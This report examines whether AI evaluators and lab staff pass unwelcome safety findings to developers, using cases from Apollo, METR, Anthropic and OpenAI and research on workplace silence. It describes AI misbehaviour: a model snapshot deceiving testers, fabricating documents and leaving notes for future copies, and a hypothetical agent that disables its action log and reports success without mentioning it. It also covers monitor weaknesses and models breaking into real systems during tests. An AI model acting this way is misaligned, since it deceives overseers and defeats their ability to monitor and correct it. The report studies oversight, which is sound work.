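# Whether evaluators, auditors and lab staff report unwelcome safety findings to AI developers

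## Who tests AI systems and how a finding becomes a report

AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build and release AI models. Before a release, and sometimes after it, people test the model for dangerous abilities (breaking into computer systems, helping a novice make a pathogen), bad behaviour such as lying, and weak safeguards. These tests are called evaluations. Testers usually give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes. Depending on the results, the developer may add protections, postpone the release or go ahead.

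Most of the people who run these tests are paid by the developer or need its permission to do their work. They are also best placed to find problems. How much a developer knows about its own models therefore depends partly on whether testers report unwelcome findings.

### The people who test

Developers do much of the testing themselves, through safety teams. These employees have the closest view of the model, but they could lose their salary, often company stock, and their standing with colleagues who want to ship. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) raised the worry that internal auditors might show "anticipatory obedience", going easy on a model to avoid being seen as slowing everyone down. Apollo offered no data for this, and as an outside evaluator it had an incentive to believe it. Still, the jobs are at risk. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees,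 saying they had broken rules on sensitive company information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026); OpenAI disputes this.

Developers also hire outside experts, such as biologists and security specialists, for knowledge their own staff lack. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls this "supplementation", meaning that the expert designs a test for the company's internal use rather than checking the company's claims. These experts depend on the developer for their fee and for any future contract.

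Specialist evaluators also test AI systems. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. It is funded mainly by donations and takes no money from AI companies, but it uses a significant amount of free model access from them. NPR noted METR's disclosure that this access and its work on unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with the companies. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, also depends on developers for early access. OpenAI agreed to give it five business days with a model called Astra before release, but SecureBio got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

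Apollo Research tests models for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. In January 2026 it became a for-profit public benefit corporation with outside investors and a product arm (Apollo Research, 2026). It generally asks the parties it works for to pay a market rate (Apollo Research, *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025), so it needs fees as well as access. Its planned customers include companies building AI agents.

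Governments run testing bodies too, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Developers don't control their staff's pay, but they can refuse to provide models for testing. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described an outside evaluator as partly a "constructive partner" to developers, a sensible approach for a body that needs them to keep providing models. In the United States, Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* announced a voluntary testing scheme with CAISI's predecessor, US AISI, in which developers chose whether to share their results with the institute.

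Anyone can test a public model, but people who do so without an invitation risk losing their access or facing legal threats, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes.

In all these arrangements, the developer sets the terms. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) concludes that independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies, which largely decide what testers examine, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees. The four work at evaluation organisations and so have a stake in the issue, but the Frontier Model Forum describes much the same arrangement from the developers' side, in which they bring in outsiders at the times and depths most likely to produce a meaningful signal. Some evaluators depend less on these invitations than others.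 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on keeping control of AI systems, wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be disappointing for Redwood but would not threaten its existence.

An evaluator is independent to the extent that it chooses its own methods, reaches its own conclusions, and can state them without the developer being able to reward or punish it. Refusing a company's money helps, but other ties can remain. METR works out of a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and it has disclosed close personal relationships between its staff and people at AI companies. Such ties are hard to avoid in a field of a few dozen organisations. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers.

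### What makes a finding unwelcome

An unwelcome finding is a result or judgement that would lose the developer money or time, or damage its reputation, if the developer acted on it or someone published it. The term refers only to these effects, so an unwelcome finding can be minor or wrong. It can also be unwelcome to only part of the company. For example, a safety team may be glad to learn of a weakness in its safeguards that the people running the launch would rather not know about.

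Whether a finding is unwelcome is separate from whether it is uncertain, but the two are easy to confuse because early warnings tend to rest on weak evidence. UK AISI described three tiers of testing. Quick automated tests take a few days and give low confidence. If they turn up something worrying, testers spend one or two weeks on manual work and, if the worry remains, several weeks on intensive expert testing. A bad result from the quick tests is both unwelcome and uncertain. "We need more evidence" may then be an honest response or a way to let the launch date go by, and the two look alike from outside. One rough check is whether the tester would attach the same caveats to a reassuring result from the same test.

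An evaluator's uncertainty can also be unwelcome. "We had four days and cannot rule this out" is awkward for a company about to release a model, and the evaluator might be tempted to leave it out of the report.

### Six steps from noticing to publishing

In a hypothetical case, a small non-profit evaluator has eight working days to test a coding agent that a developer plans to launch soon afterwards. The evaluator gives it 400 tasks. In three of them, the agent switches off the program that logs its actions, finishes the job, and reports success without mentioning the log. A proper fix would take six weeks.

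First, someone has to notice the problem. The tester can't read 400 long transcripts in eight days, so she reads a random 40 and leaves the rest to an automated grader, which checks only whether the code works. All three runs pass that check, and the chance that none of them is among her 40 is about 73%. Real evaluators also face more material than they can read. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that when METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident at OpenAI in mid-2026, there was so much material that they had to hand a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

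A tester who happens to find one of the three runs in which the agent disabled the logging program, and then finds the other two, has to judge whether the behaviour is serious. It occurred in under 1% of the 400 runs. The agent may have disabled the program because it clashed with the task, as an engineer would disable a faulty tool, or it may have been avoiding oversight. UK AISI has said it hopes eventually to define in advance which results would count as crossing a danger threshold. Without such a definition, the tester has to decide what counts after seeing the result, with the launch date in mind, and it is tempting to dismiss the result as an artefact of the test set-up.

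If the tester thinks a finding matters, she has to raise it. Voice means raising a concern with someone able to act on it, and silence means knowingly holding it back. By these definitions, a tester who never opened the three transcripts was not silent, but one who complained about them only to a friend was. How a tester words her concern also matters a lot. A developer would have to respond to "The agent turned off its own log and hid it", but could simply say yes to "We saw something odd with the logging, could that be our set-up?"

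Next, the finding has to stay in the written report. The draft goes to the developer, which checks the facts and marks anything confidential. Suppose the draft reads, "In three runs the agent disabled its logging and did not disclose this." After two rounds of comments, it might read, "In rare cases the agent interacted with monitoring tools in unexpected ways." The new sentence is true, but a reader would learn almost nothing from it. Some cuts are legitimate, since printing the exact command that defeats the log would help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend letting developers redact only sensitive information, while the evaluator keeps editorial control and states whether any redaction affects the conclusions. Common practice falls short of this, and evaluators told NPR that no standards exist for what such reports include or leave out.

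The report then has to reach someone who can act on it. In the invented case, it goes to the employee who manages relations with evaluators and has no say over the launch date. This employee reduces the 40 pages to one line for the launch meeting: "External testing complete, no blocking issues." The executive who could have delayed the release never hears about the log. To prevent this, Charnock and colleagues want developers to make a named senior employee accountable for reviewing findings, and to send serious or unresolved ones to the board or another oversight body.

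The last step, if it happens, is publication. Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a public report that often mentions evaluation results. The card in this case mentions that "external testers assessed the model's behaviour under monitoring". The evaluator might publish a fuller account on its own website if its access terms allow.

The finding can disappear without any of these people lying. If it had a nine in ten chance of surviving each step, and the steps were independent, it would reach the decision-maker 59% of the time and the public 53% of the time. The steps probably aren't independent, because the same launch date and the same wish to be invited back affect several of them. People further along cannot see what was dropped earlier, so a published record with few unwelcome findings could mean safe models, shallow tests or heavily softened reports.

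### Three audiences

The word "reported" does not specify whom an evaluator told about a problem. Evaluators usually tell the developer first, and often they should, because the developer can fix the flaw before anyone exploits it. Evaluators get this early access partly by promising confidentiality. Under the policy in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved know what an unreleased model can do, or even which company made it, and staff who comment on developers may use only public information. These rules are reasonable because a leak would jeopardize METR's access. But a METR researcher who has seen something alarming cannot hint at it in a personal blog post, and can make it public only through METR's official publications, if at all.

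Regulators may learn very little about what evaluators find. UK AISI, an arm of the British government, does some of the testing and so learns the results directly, but it has said that the science is too young for it to certify a model as safe. When a private evaluator does the testing, a government may depend on the developer to pass on the results. Charnock and colleagues list a government body among the places where an evaluator could take a serious concern, but they would add this option later, once their proposed form of assessment has matured.

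The public tends to get conclusions without the evidence. Buck Shlegeris calls one version of this "evidence-laundering", which he says he does not mean as an insult. An assessor sees private information, uses it to answer a question, and passes on only the answer. This lets outsiders learn something about a company that would never open its files to them. But a reader who gets "based on private facts, things look ok" cannot tell a faithful summary from a softened one. In the invented case, the evaluator may have been frank with the developer about all three runs, while a regulator heard nothing and the public read a sentence in a system card.

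### Evaluations and audits

People often call all of this auditing, and Apollo Research in 2023 counted the evaluation of AI systems as one of five kinds of audit. Using separate terms is clearer. An evaluation measures something about a model, such as how often it complies with dangerous requests. An auditor examines whatever records and systems are needed to judge whether a company meets a standard or its own claims, and then gives an opinion. An evaluator could report that the agent switched off its log in three runs out of 400. An auditor would check whether the developer had promised that its monitors catch such behaviour, test whether they do, and sign a statement either way.

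Most current work is evaluation, partly because outside testers have had limited access. They have typically reached models through an API, a remote connection for sending inputs and reading outputs, which doesn't show them how a company supervises its models internally. This has begun to change. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems, and METR and Redwood Research later worked on site at OpenAI for six days. Charnock and colleagues call these embedded assessments. They bring outsiders closer to what an auditor would need to see, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host more.

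An auditor also needs a standard to audit against, and there is no settled one. Little currently obliges developers to submit to an audit. Illinois will require annual third-party audits of large developers from 2028, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits the companies that sign it to independent external evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) offers eight design principles for a fuller system, as a long-term vision. The organisations doing the work have mostly been careful not to overstate their role. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR describing its early work with developers as informal pilots, without formal arrangements or commitments on access.

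An auditor with a written standard has less room to soften a result than an evaluator does, because the company either meets the requirement or does not. An evaluator has to decide for itself that a problem in three of 400 runs is worth raising, and then defend that view to the company that decides whether to invite it back. But a standard covers only what its drafters thought of, so if none of them imagined an agent switching off its own log, an auditor could pass the company in good faith.

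## Unwelcome findings that evaluators have reported, and what developers did

Outside evaluators have reported unwelcome findings to AI developers, and some of those findings are public. The best-documented cases mostly involve the developers Anthropic and OpenAI and the evaluators Apollo Research and METR.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo to examine an early snapshot of the model, saved partway through development. Apollo tested whether the model would sabotage or deceive the people running it. Most of the tests began with a system prompt (a standing instruction the model reads before anything else) telling it to pursue some goal "at any cost".

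The snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied, and it sometimes kept up the deception when Apollo questioned it afterwards. In some runs it fabricated legal documents or left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, and it judged the snapshot too weak to cause a catastrophe. Apollo still advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot, even inside the company.

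Anthropic published Apollo's summary, including the advice, in the model's system card, and Fortune (2025) reported it within days. Anthropic accepted much of the criticism. Its own testers had seen similar behaviour, and it called the increase over its previous model highly concerning. It said the snapshot behaved this way mostly because it obeyed harmful system prompts too readily, a fault Anthropic had not yet fixed when Apollo ran the tests. It also thought the scenarios were artificial, with toy company names such as "SocialMedia Co."

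Anthropic then released a later version of the model without Apollo's results on it. It judged from its own tests of similar scenarios that the final model behaved roughly as well as others already in use. That may be right, but readers had only Anthropic's word that the problem Apollo had found was fixed. The obvious check was for Apollo to repeat its tests on the later version, and Anthropic did not explain in the card why this hadn't happened.

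This is still the clearest public case of a paid evaluator telling its client not to release a model. How much difference the advice made is unclear, because Anthropic already knew of the problem and would probably have worked on it anyway.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Since October 2025, Anthropic has published risk reports in which it argues that the danger from its current models is low. METR has reviewed several of them. In most of these reviews, METR assesses Anthropic's argument and evidence rather than building its own case.

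The first report was a trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). It argued that the risk of Anthropic's models autonomously taking actions that would contribute to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR agreed with the conclusion, and Anthropic released the review alongside its own report.

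METR had more complaints about the next report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6. In March 2026, METR (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it doubted that Anthropic's tests for bad behaviour were sensitive enough. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than usual. METR noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, and suspected there might be more. It added that it was more confident that the risk was very low because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

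The sharpest disagreement came in May 2026. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not automate research and development, particularly the work of AI researchers. Automating that work might speed up AI progress dangerously. The model had already maxed out most of Anthropic's tests of this ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it, and reported that none of them thought it could.

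After asking for the details, METR reported in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that five of the 16 respondents had at first given a more worrying answer. Anthropic sent those five direct messages to clarify what they meant. Four ended up giving the reassuring answer. The fifth never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted this person as a "no".

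METR also objected to the survey form. The lowest probability staff could choose was "unlikely", defined as below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was 1%. The survey's title and introduction described its purpose as helping to rule the danger in or out, and a heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". METR warned that employees might feel more pressure to give a low-risk answer in conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed these five hard, though it had seen only summaries of the exchanges.

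METR (2026) concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate and that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on that evidence alone. It still accepted that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the absence of credible reports that the model had automated a whole field of research during months of public use.

METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft of this review on April 14. Anthropic was expected to correct the miscount and one overstatement, so METR wrote a second version that accounted for those changes. It published both versions and told readers to use the original. If it had published only the second, the miscount would have appeared in an appendix as already dealt with.

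Two further reviews covered Anthropic's August 2026 report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote one of them, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no cuts, and the reviewers changed some wording but none of their conclusions.

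The other review drew on much more investigation. METR had spent months studying how far AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models the company had in mid-July was low. Anthropic had said those models had not crossed its early warning threshold, but METR thought they plausibly had.

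Part of the gap was between Anthropic's private and public accounts. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of the August report described AI as speeding up Anthropic's research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but considered an overall speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was defensible but omitted most of the uncertainty.

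METR published its fuller study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the same day. METR stated its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this was confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

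Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that withholding details made METR's work harder to check, but thought publishing them would give rivals a roadmap. He also promised a report on how Anthropic measured up to its own safety policy.

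Anthropic did not immediately adopt METR's view of the threshold. Within days it released Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged in the system card that the model did not cross the threshold for speeding up AI research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought that nobody could say this with confidence after reading METR's estimate. Ajeya Cotra of METR had also said that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

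In four of these five reviews, METR clearly accepted that the overall danger was low but criticised how Anthropic had argued for that conclusion. The danger may in fact have been low, or an evaluator with a relationship to protect may find it easier to criticise a survey than a conclusion. METR's reasons suggest that the danger was low, at least for Opus 4.6, since outsiders can see whether months of public use have led to disaster. The November review is also evidence that METR was not just protecting the relationship, because it disputed a judgement that Anthropic cared about while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

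### The review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests

In 2025 OpenAI planned to release gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone could download and modify. Someone might retrain it to help with biological weapons or hacking, so OpenAI first tried this itself to see how dangerous the result would be. Because few outsiders have the equipment to run such an experiment, OpenAI asked METR and other reviewers to comment on its methods, as it explained in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

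OpenAI would consider only recommendations that it could carry out in 14 business days with data it could obtain, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the model was a good idea. Within those limits, METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. The recommendations went to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group.

OpenAI reported in the system card that it had adopted nine recommendations. METR counted eight as implemented and one of the urgent ones as only partly addressed. OpenAI adopted five of the seven recommendations on how to bring out the model's full abilities, but only two of the six proposals for extra tests. It gave METR reasons for the recommendations it turned down.

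One of the recommendations OpenAI adopted was to check ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in biology lab instructions. It mattered because it was the only one of four biology tests on which an earlier OpenAI model had not beaten human experts. The check showed that an older version of the test made models look better than they were, so OpenAI retested all the models on a corrected version. This outside criticism made the model look less dangerous, so it was presumably easy for OpenAI to accept.

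OpenAI only partly addressed the recommendation that would have constrained it more. METR asked it to publish clear criteria for when a model counts as having "High" capability, the level that matters under OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI answered that it makes this judgement through "a holistic process". When METR raised the matter again after seeing OpenAI's paper, OpenAI said it had internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, fixed in advance. It did not share the thresholds or how it had set them.

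METR published this account in October 2025, after the release, and needed OpenAI's approval to do so. OpenAI asked METR to remove a comparison between the final paper and an earlier draft, saying that drafts are confidential. METR disclosed the cut and said that its conclusions had not changed. The published account still shows that OpenAI kept its thresholds private, but readers cannot see how OpenAI's description of them changed between drafts.

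### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Each company relaxed some of its safety filters so that the other could run its tests, and both published their findings on August 27.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's part of the exercise. The main tool was an AI agent that played the user in thousands of simulated conversations. A version of Anthropic's Claude scored the results, usually with the tested model's identity hidden. The evaluation found no model badly misaligned. OpenAI's o3 matched or outperformed Anthropic's own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with clearly harmful requests, usually without the simulated user offering even a flimsy excuse. Every model except o3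 showed some sycophancy, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. In the worst cases, models ended up encouraging simulated users who seemed delusional.

OpenAI found a different weakness when it tested Claude. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reported that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of questions when they were uncertain. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often but also made more things up.

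Anthropic and OpenAI exchanged results before publication to avoid serious misunderstandings. Bowman and colleagues wrote that they had learned about the limits of Anthropic's models from OpenAI's results, but they named no change that Anthropic had made as a result.

Neither company relied on the other for fees or its next contract, and each had a commercial reason to find fault, which should make for franker testing. But each also had good reason to be polite, because it knew the other was about to publish findings on its models. All the models were already on sale, so the testing did not put either company's launch date at risk. Shortly afterwards, according to Techzine, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access in a dispute over its terms of use, though both companies said this had nothing to do with the exercise.

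### Government institutes, and a request for files

Developers say they have fixed faults that government testers found. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits CAISI and UK AISI with work that led to "concrete improvements" in the company's systems, including its protections against biological misuse. OpenAI doesn't describe the faults there or say whether it fixed them before or after release, so readers can't judge how serious they were or whether the fixes were complete.

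UK AISI has also published a report on unsanctioned behaviour by Claude Mythos 5 during cybersecurity tests. In September 2026 Anthropic said it planned to examine the records of that incident.

Outside scrutiny can also reveal a problem before the outsider has examined anything. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the tests were misconfigured. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did). In August, while preparing transcripts that METR had requested, its staff noticed a batch that the search had missed and found a fourth incident in it. METR's request led staff to the batch, though Anthropic might have found it anyway. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity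 incidents* (2026) reports that a wider search followed, covering about 481 million transcripts, and found no further cases as serious.

METR's three-week test of Anthropic's internal monitoring found new weaknesses, as did a similar test that METR and Redwood Research later ran at OpenAI, according to METR's *Updates*.

### Whether a finding has stopped a release

No developer in these cases said that it had delayed or cancelled a release because of an outsider's findings. Claude Opus 4 comes closest. Anthropic did not release the snapshot that Apollo warned about, but did not say that the warning had affected the release date or the decision.

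Developers do hold models back for safety reasons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger protections against their use for hacking. He estimated that Anthropic probably gave up a good part of a several-month lead by waiting. In the statement, which Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces, Amodei does not cite an outside finding as the reason for the delay.

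Outsiders have rarely been in a position to stop a launch, so these cases don't show that developers ignore them whenever one is at stake. METR published its criticism of the Opus 4.6 survey in May, when customers had been using the model since February. Its November review concerned models from July. The gpt-oss reviewers were involved early enough, but OpenAI had not asked them about the release. Apollo is the only evaluator in these cases known to have advised on whether to deploy a model.

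### Findings that never became public

These cases show that evaluators sometimes report unwelcome findings, but not how often, because there is no count of the findings that evaluators softened or withheld. If ten unwelcome findings are public, evaluators might have had 12 in total and published nearly all of them, or had 200 and published one in 20.

The published cases are also unlikely to be typical. Developers decided whom to admit and what to show them, and an evaluator that a company had turned away for being difficult would not appear here. Nearly everything above concerns Anthropic and OpenAI, although Google and Meta did take part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic and OpenAI allow a fair amount of criticism and may not resemble other developers. Even at Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, had not used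 its power to request an outside review of the August 2026 report, as Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes.

Most of the published findings were also fairly easy for the developer to accept. Apollo's warning was about a version that Anthropic had since replaced. METR usually paired its criticisms with agreement that the risk was low, and Anthropic and OpenAI tested models that were already on sale. The most important finding would be an evaluator's conclusion, a week before launch, that the model is dangerous and that the developer has no quick fix. No case here shows what happens then, either because no evaluator has reached such a conclusion or because it stayed private.

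Some arrangements would make suppression easier to detect. While METR was reviewing the February 2026 report, Anthropic could veto publication of the review, but it let METR say publicly that the review was under way. If Anthropic had used its veto, people would have noticed that the review never appeared. For the November work, METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's conclusions depended on the removed material, which makes "no redactions" a meaningful statement.

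But both arrangements protect only what an evaluator has already written down. They wouldn't reveal a worry that a tester dismissed as a quirk of the set-up, or a sentence that the evaluator toned down before the developer saw a draft. In the earlier example of an agent that switched off its own log, the tester could have dropped the matter in the first week, and nothing in METR's terms would have brought it to light.

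## Why people hold back bad news

The tester who found that the agent had switched off its own log had reasons to say nothing. She could expect an awkward conversation and some risk to her employer's next contract, and her report might well not change the launch. Much of the research on why people keep quiet at work fits the idea that they roughly weigh such drawbacks against the good that speaking up might do.

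### A model of the decision

In this model, a person reports a concern when

pB + d > qC

Here p is the chance that the report changes something, and B is the value the person puts on that change. The person's sense of duty, d, counts even if nothing changes. The chance of retaliation is q, and C is the harm it would do to the person. Retaliation includes dismissal and lost work, as well as milder penalties such as a reputation for being difficult. All five terms are the person's own estimates, so a tester who wrongly believes that the developer retaliates will act as if it does.

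To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the tester values a proper fix at 100 points and thinks her report has a 40% chance of bringing it about. Duty adds 4 points. She puts the chance of retaliation at 20% and the harm it would do her at 150 points. The expected benefit of reporting is 44 points and the expected harm is 30, so she reports. Now suppose the developer publicly announces the launch date first, and she concludes that her report is only half as likely to change anything. The expected benefit falls to 24 points and she keeps quiet, even though nobody has threatened her and the chance of retaliation is still 20%.

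If protection also halved the chance of retaliation, the right side would drop to 15 and she would speak up again. But protection does much less for someone who thinks reporting is pointless. With p at zero, only the 4 points of duty remain, so she would report only if she thought the chance of retaliation was below 3%.

Nobody does these calculations explicitly, and people can also report a finding only partly, for instance by raising it as a question. The terms are also linked. A more serious finding makes a fix more valuable, but it probably also costs the developer more, which gives the tester more to fear.

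### The mum effect

People are slow to deliver bad news even when they have nothing to lose. Psychologists call this the mum effect, from "keeping mum about undesirable messages". The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* describes a 1970 experiment by Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser in which participants thought they had come to compare deodorants. They overheard that a man named Glenn Lester should call home at once, some because there was very good news for him and others because there was very bad news. Lester, who had no power over any of them, then walked in. Nine participants with good news gave him the whole message straight away, but only two with bad news did. The rest of the bad-news group took longer, and they were more likely to tell him to call home without saying what kind of news it was.

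Psychologists disagree about why people hold back bad news. Charles Bond and Evan Anderson asked participants to give people their test results. Participants who thought the test-taker could see them delivered bad results much more slowly than good ones, while those who thought they were out of sight delivered both equally fast. This suggests that people hesitate to look considerate. *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, a paper on an experiment with 309 participants, found more support for a private fear of upsetting the recipient. Its participants were also just as reluctant to give bad news by text message or email as face to face, so letting testers report in writing may not help much.

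The reluctance seems to grow with the news. Dibble (2008), in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, had 114 participants give strangers high, medium or low scores on a fake test, and their reluctance rose steadily as the scores fell. In *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in five European cities. Finders returned fewer cards with bad news than with good news, but only if the message was important. (Madrid was the exception.)

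In the model, the mum effect is a small disadvantage to the messenger each time they deliver bad news, so it is simplest to subtract it from d. It is probably weaker among evaluators than among these participants, who had no particular duty to tell anyone anything. The Decision Lab also describes a survey of over 300 public utility employees, which found that people who were unsure of their role distorted messages to their superiors more. An evaluator whose contract requires it to report every serious result has less reason to be unsure of its role than one with a vague brief to "share insights".

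### Silence at work

A boss, unlike Glenn Lester, can affect the messenger's career. In *Organizational silence* (2000), Morrison and Milliken argued that withholding information about problems is a collective habit in many organisations rather than a series of private decisions. Employees come to share the beliefs that speaking up is dangerous (a high q) and that it makes no difference (a low p). NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* cites a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly.

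Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees in fields such as finance, consulting and pharmaceuticals. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to tell their bosses about an issue they thought was important. Twelve of the 40 feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", 11 feared damaging relationships they relied on, 10 thought speaking up would be futile, nine feared losing their job or a promotion, and eight worried about harming someone else. Many gave more than one reason.

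The order of these reasons means little because the sample was small and all the interviewees were part-time business students. But futility came up about as often as punishment, which supports including p separately in the model. Interviewees feared being labeled a "troublemaker" partly because they expected colleagues to stop trusting them and leave them out of discussions, which would make their jobs harder. An evaluator that needs answers from a developer's engineers has a similar worry.

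Milliken and colleagues thought that deciding whether to speak up resembled weighing expected harms against benefits, but they warned that frightened people tend to recall whatever confirms their fear and so overestimate the danger. Many interviewees had also learned from what happened to others to keep quiet. In 26 of the 34 cases, they said that colleagues knew about the issue and were also uncomfortable raising it.

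### Psychological safety

Amy Edmondson, a researcher on teamwork, uses the term "psychological safety" for a climate in which people can admit a mistake or raise a problem without expecting others to humiliate or punish them. The idea owes a lot to a result in her paper *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), which compared drug errors in eight hospital units. Units whose members rated their nurse manager more highly had higher rates of detected errors, though Edmondson had expected to find fewer errors in the better-led units. According to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*, the best units appeared to make over ten times as many errors as the worst.

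Edmondson's explanation was that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report errors. A second researcher, who did not know her results or her hypothesis, interviewed and observed the staff. In the two units with the most reported errors, nurses told him that mistakes were "natural and normal to document", as CIO Insight recounts. A nurse in a unit with a punitive manager said that after a mistake she "was made to feel like a two-year-old", according to Harvard Magazine.

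The study covered only eight units, and Edmondson arrived at the explanation after seeing the data. The nurses were also reporting their own errors, which makes them more like a developer's safety staff than an outside evaluator. Still, the study is a good reason not to treat the number of reported problems as a measure of danger. Edmondson also told Harvard Magazine that the effect applies to small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, and not to whole organisations. A developer could therefore have one team that reports everything and another that reports almost nothing.

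### The deaf effect

Speaking up achieves little if the person in charge won't listen. Researchers who study failing software projects use the term "deaf effect" for when a manager does not hear, ignores or overrules a warning and carries on with the project. *What happens when internal auditors experience that managers turn a deaf ear* (Sarens and Nuijten, 2016) collects 11 cases from senior internal auditors in the Netherlands, mostly at financial companies. Internal auditors check their own organisation's projects but do not answer to the managers who run them. They resemble AI evaluators more closely than the business students do, because delivering bad news is part of their job.

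Some managers made sure they never heard the warning. One stopped answering an auditor's calls and cancelled their meetings, but picked up within seconds when a colleague called at the auditor's request.

Others listened but did nothing. One manager told the chief auditor that the audit staff lacked the knowledge to judge such a complicated project. A risk director told another auditor that he was very happy with the audit and wanted to stay informed. The auditor took a while to realise that their pleasant meetings were a way of keeping his warning from affecting the project.

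Managers who overruled a warning often used procedure to do it. In one case, an auditor's note listed major concerns, but the project's steering committee would not discuss it until he had updated it with newer data and more interviews. His professional standards made this request hard to refuse. An AI developer could do much the same by asking an evaluator to repeat its tests on a newer version of the model. The request might be scientifically sound, but it would also use up the days before launch.

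All 11 auditors eventually went to the manager's superiors, and in eight cases the organisation then stopped, redirected or restructured the project. These cases don't show how often auditors keep quiet, because Sarens and Nuijten had asked for ones in which an auditor gave a warning and met resistance. Internal auditors also know whom to go to, whereas an outside evaluator may deal with a single employee at the developer and have no way to reach anyone more senior. Even for those who can reach senior staff, doing so can be risky. One programme manager threatened to ruin an auditor's career if he persisted in telling the manager's superiors.

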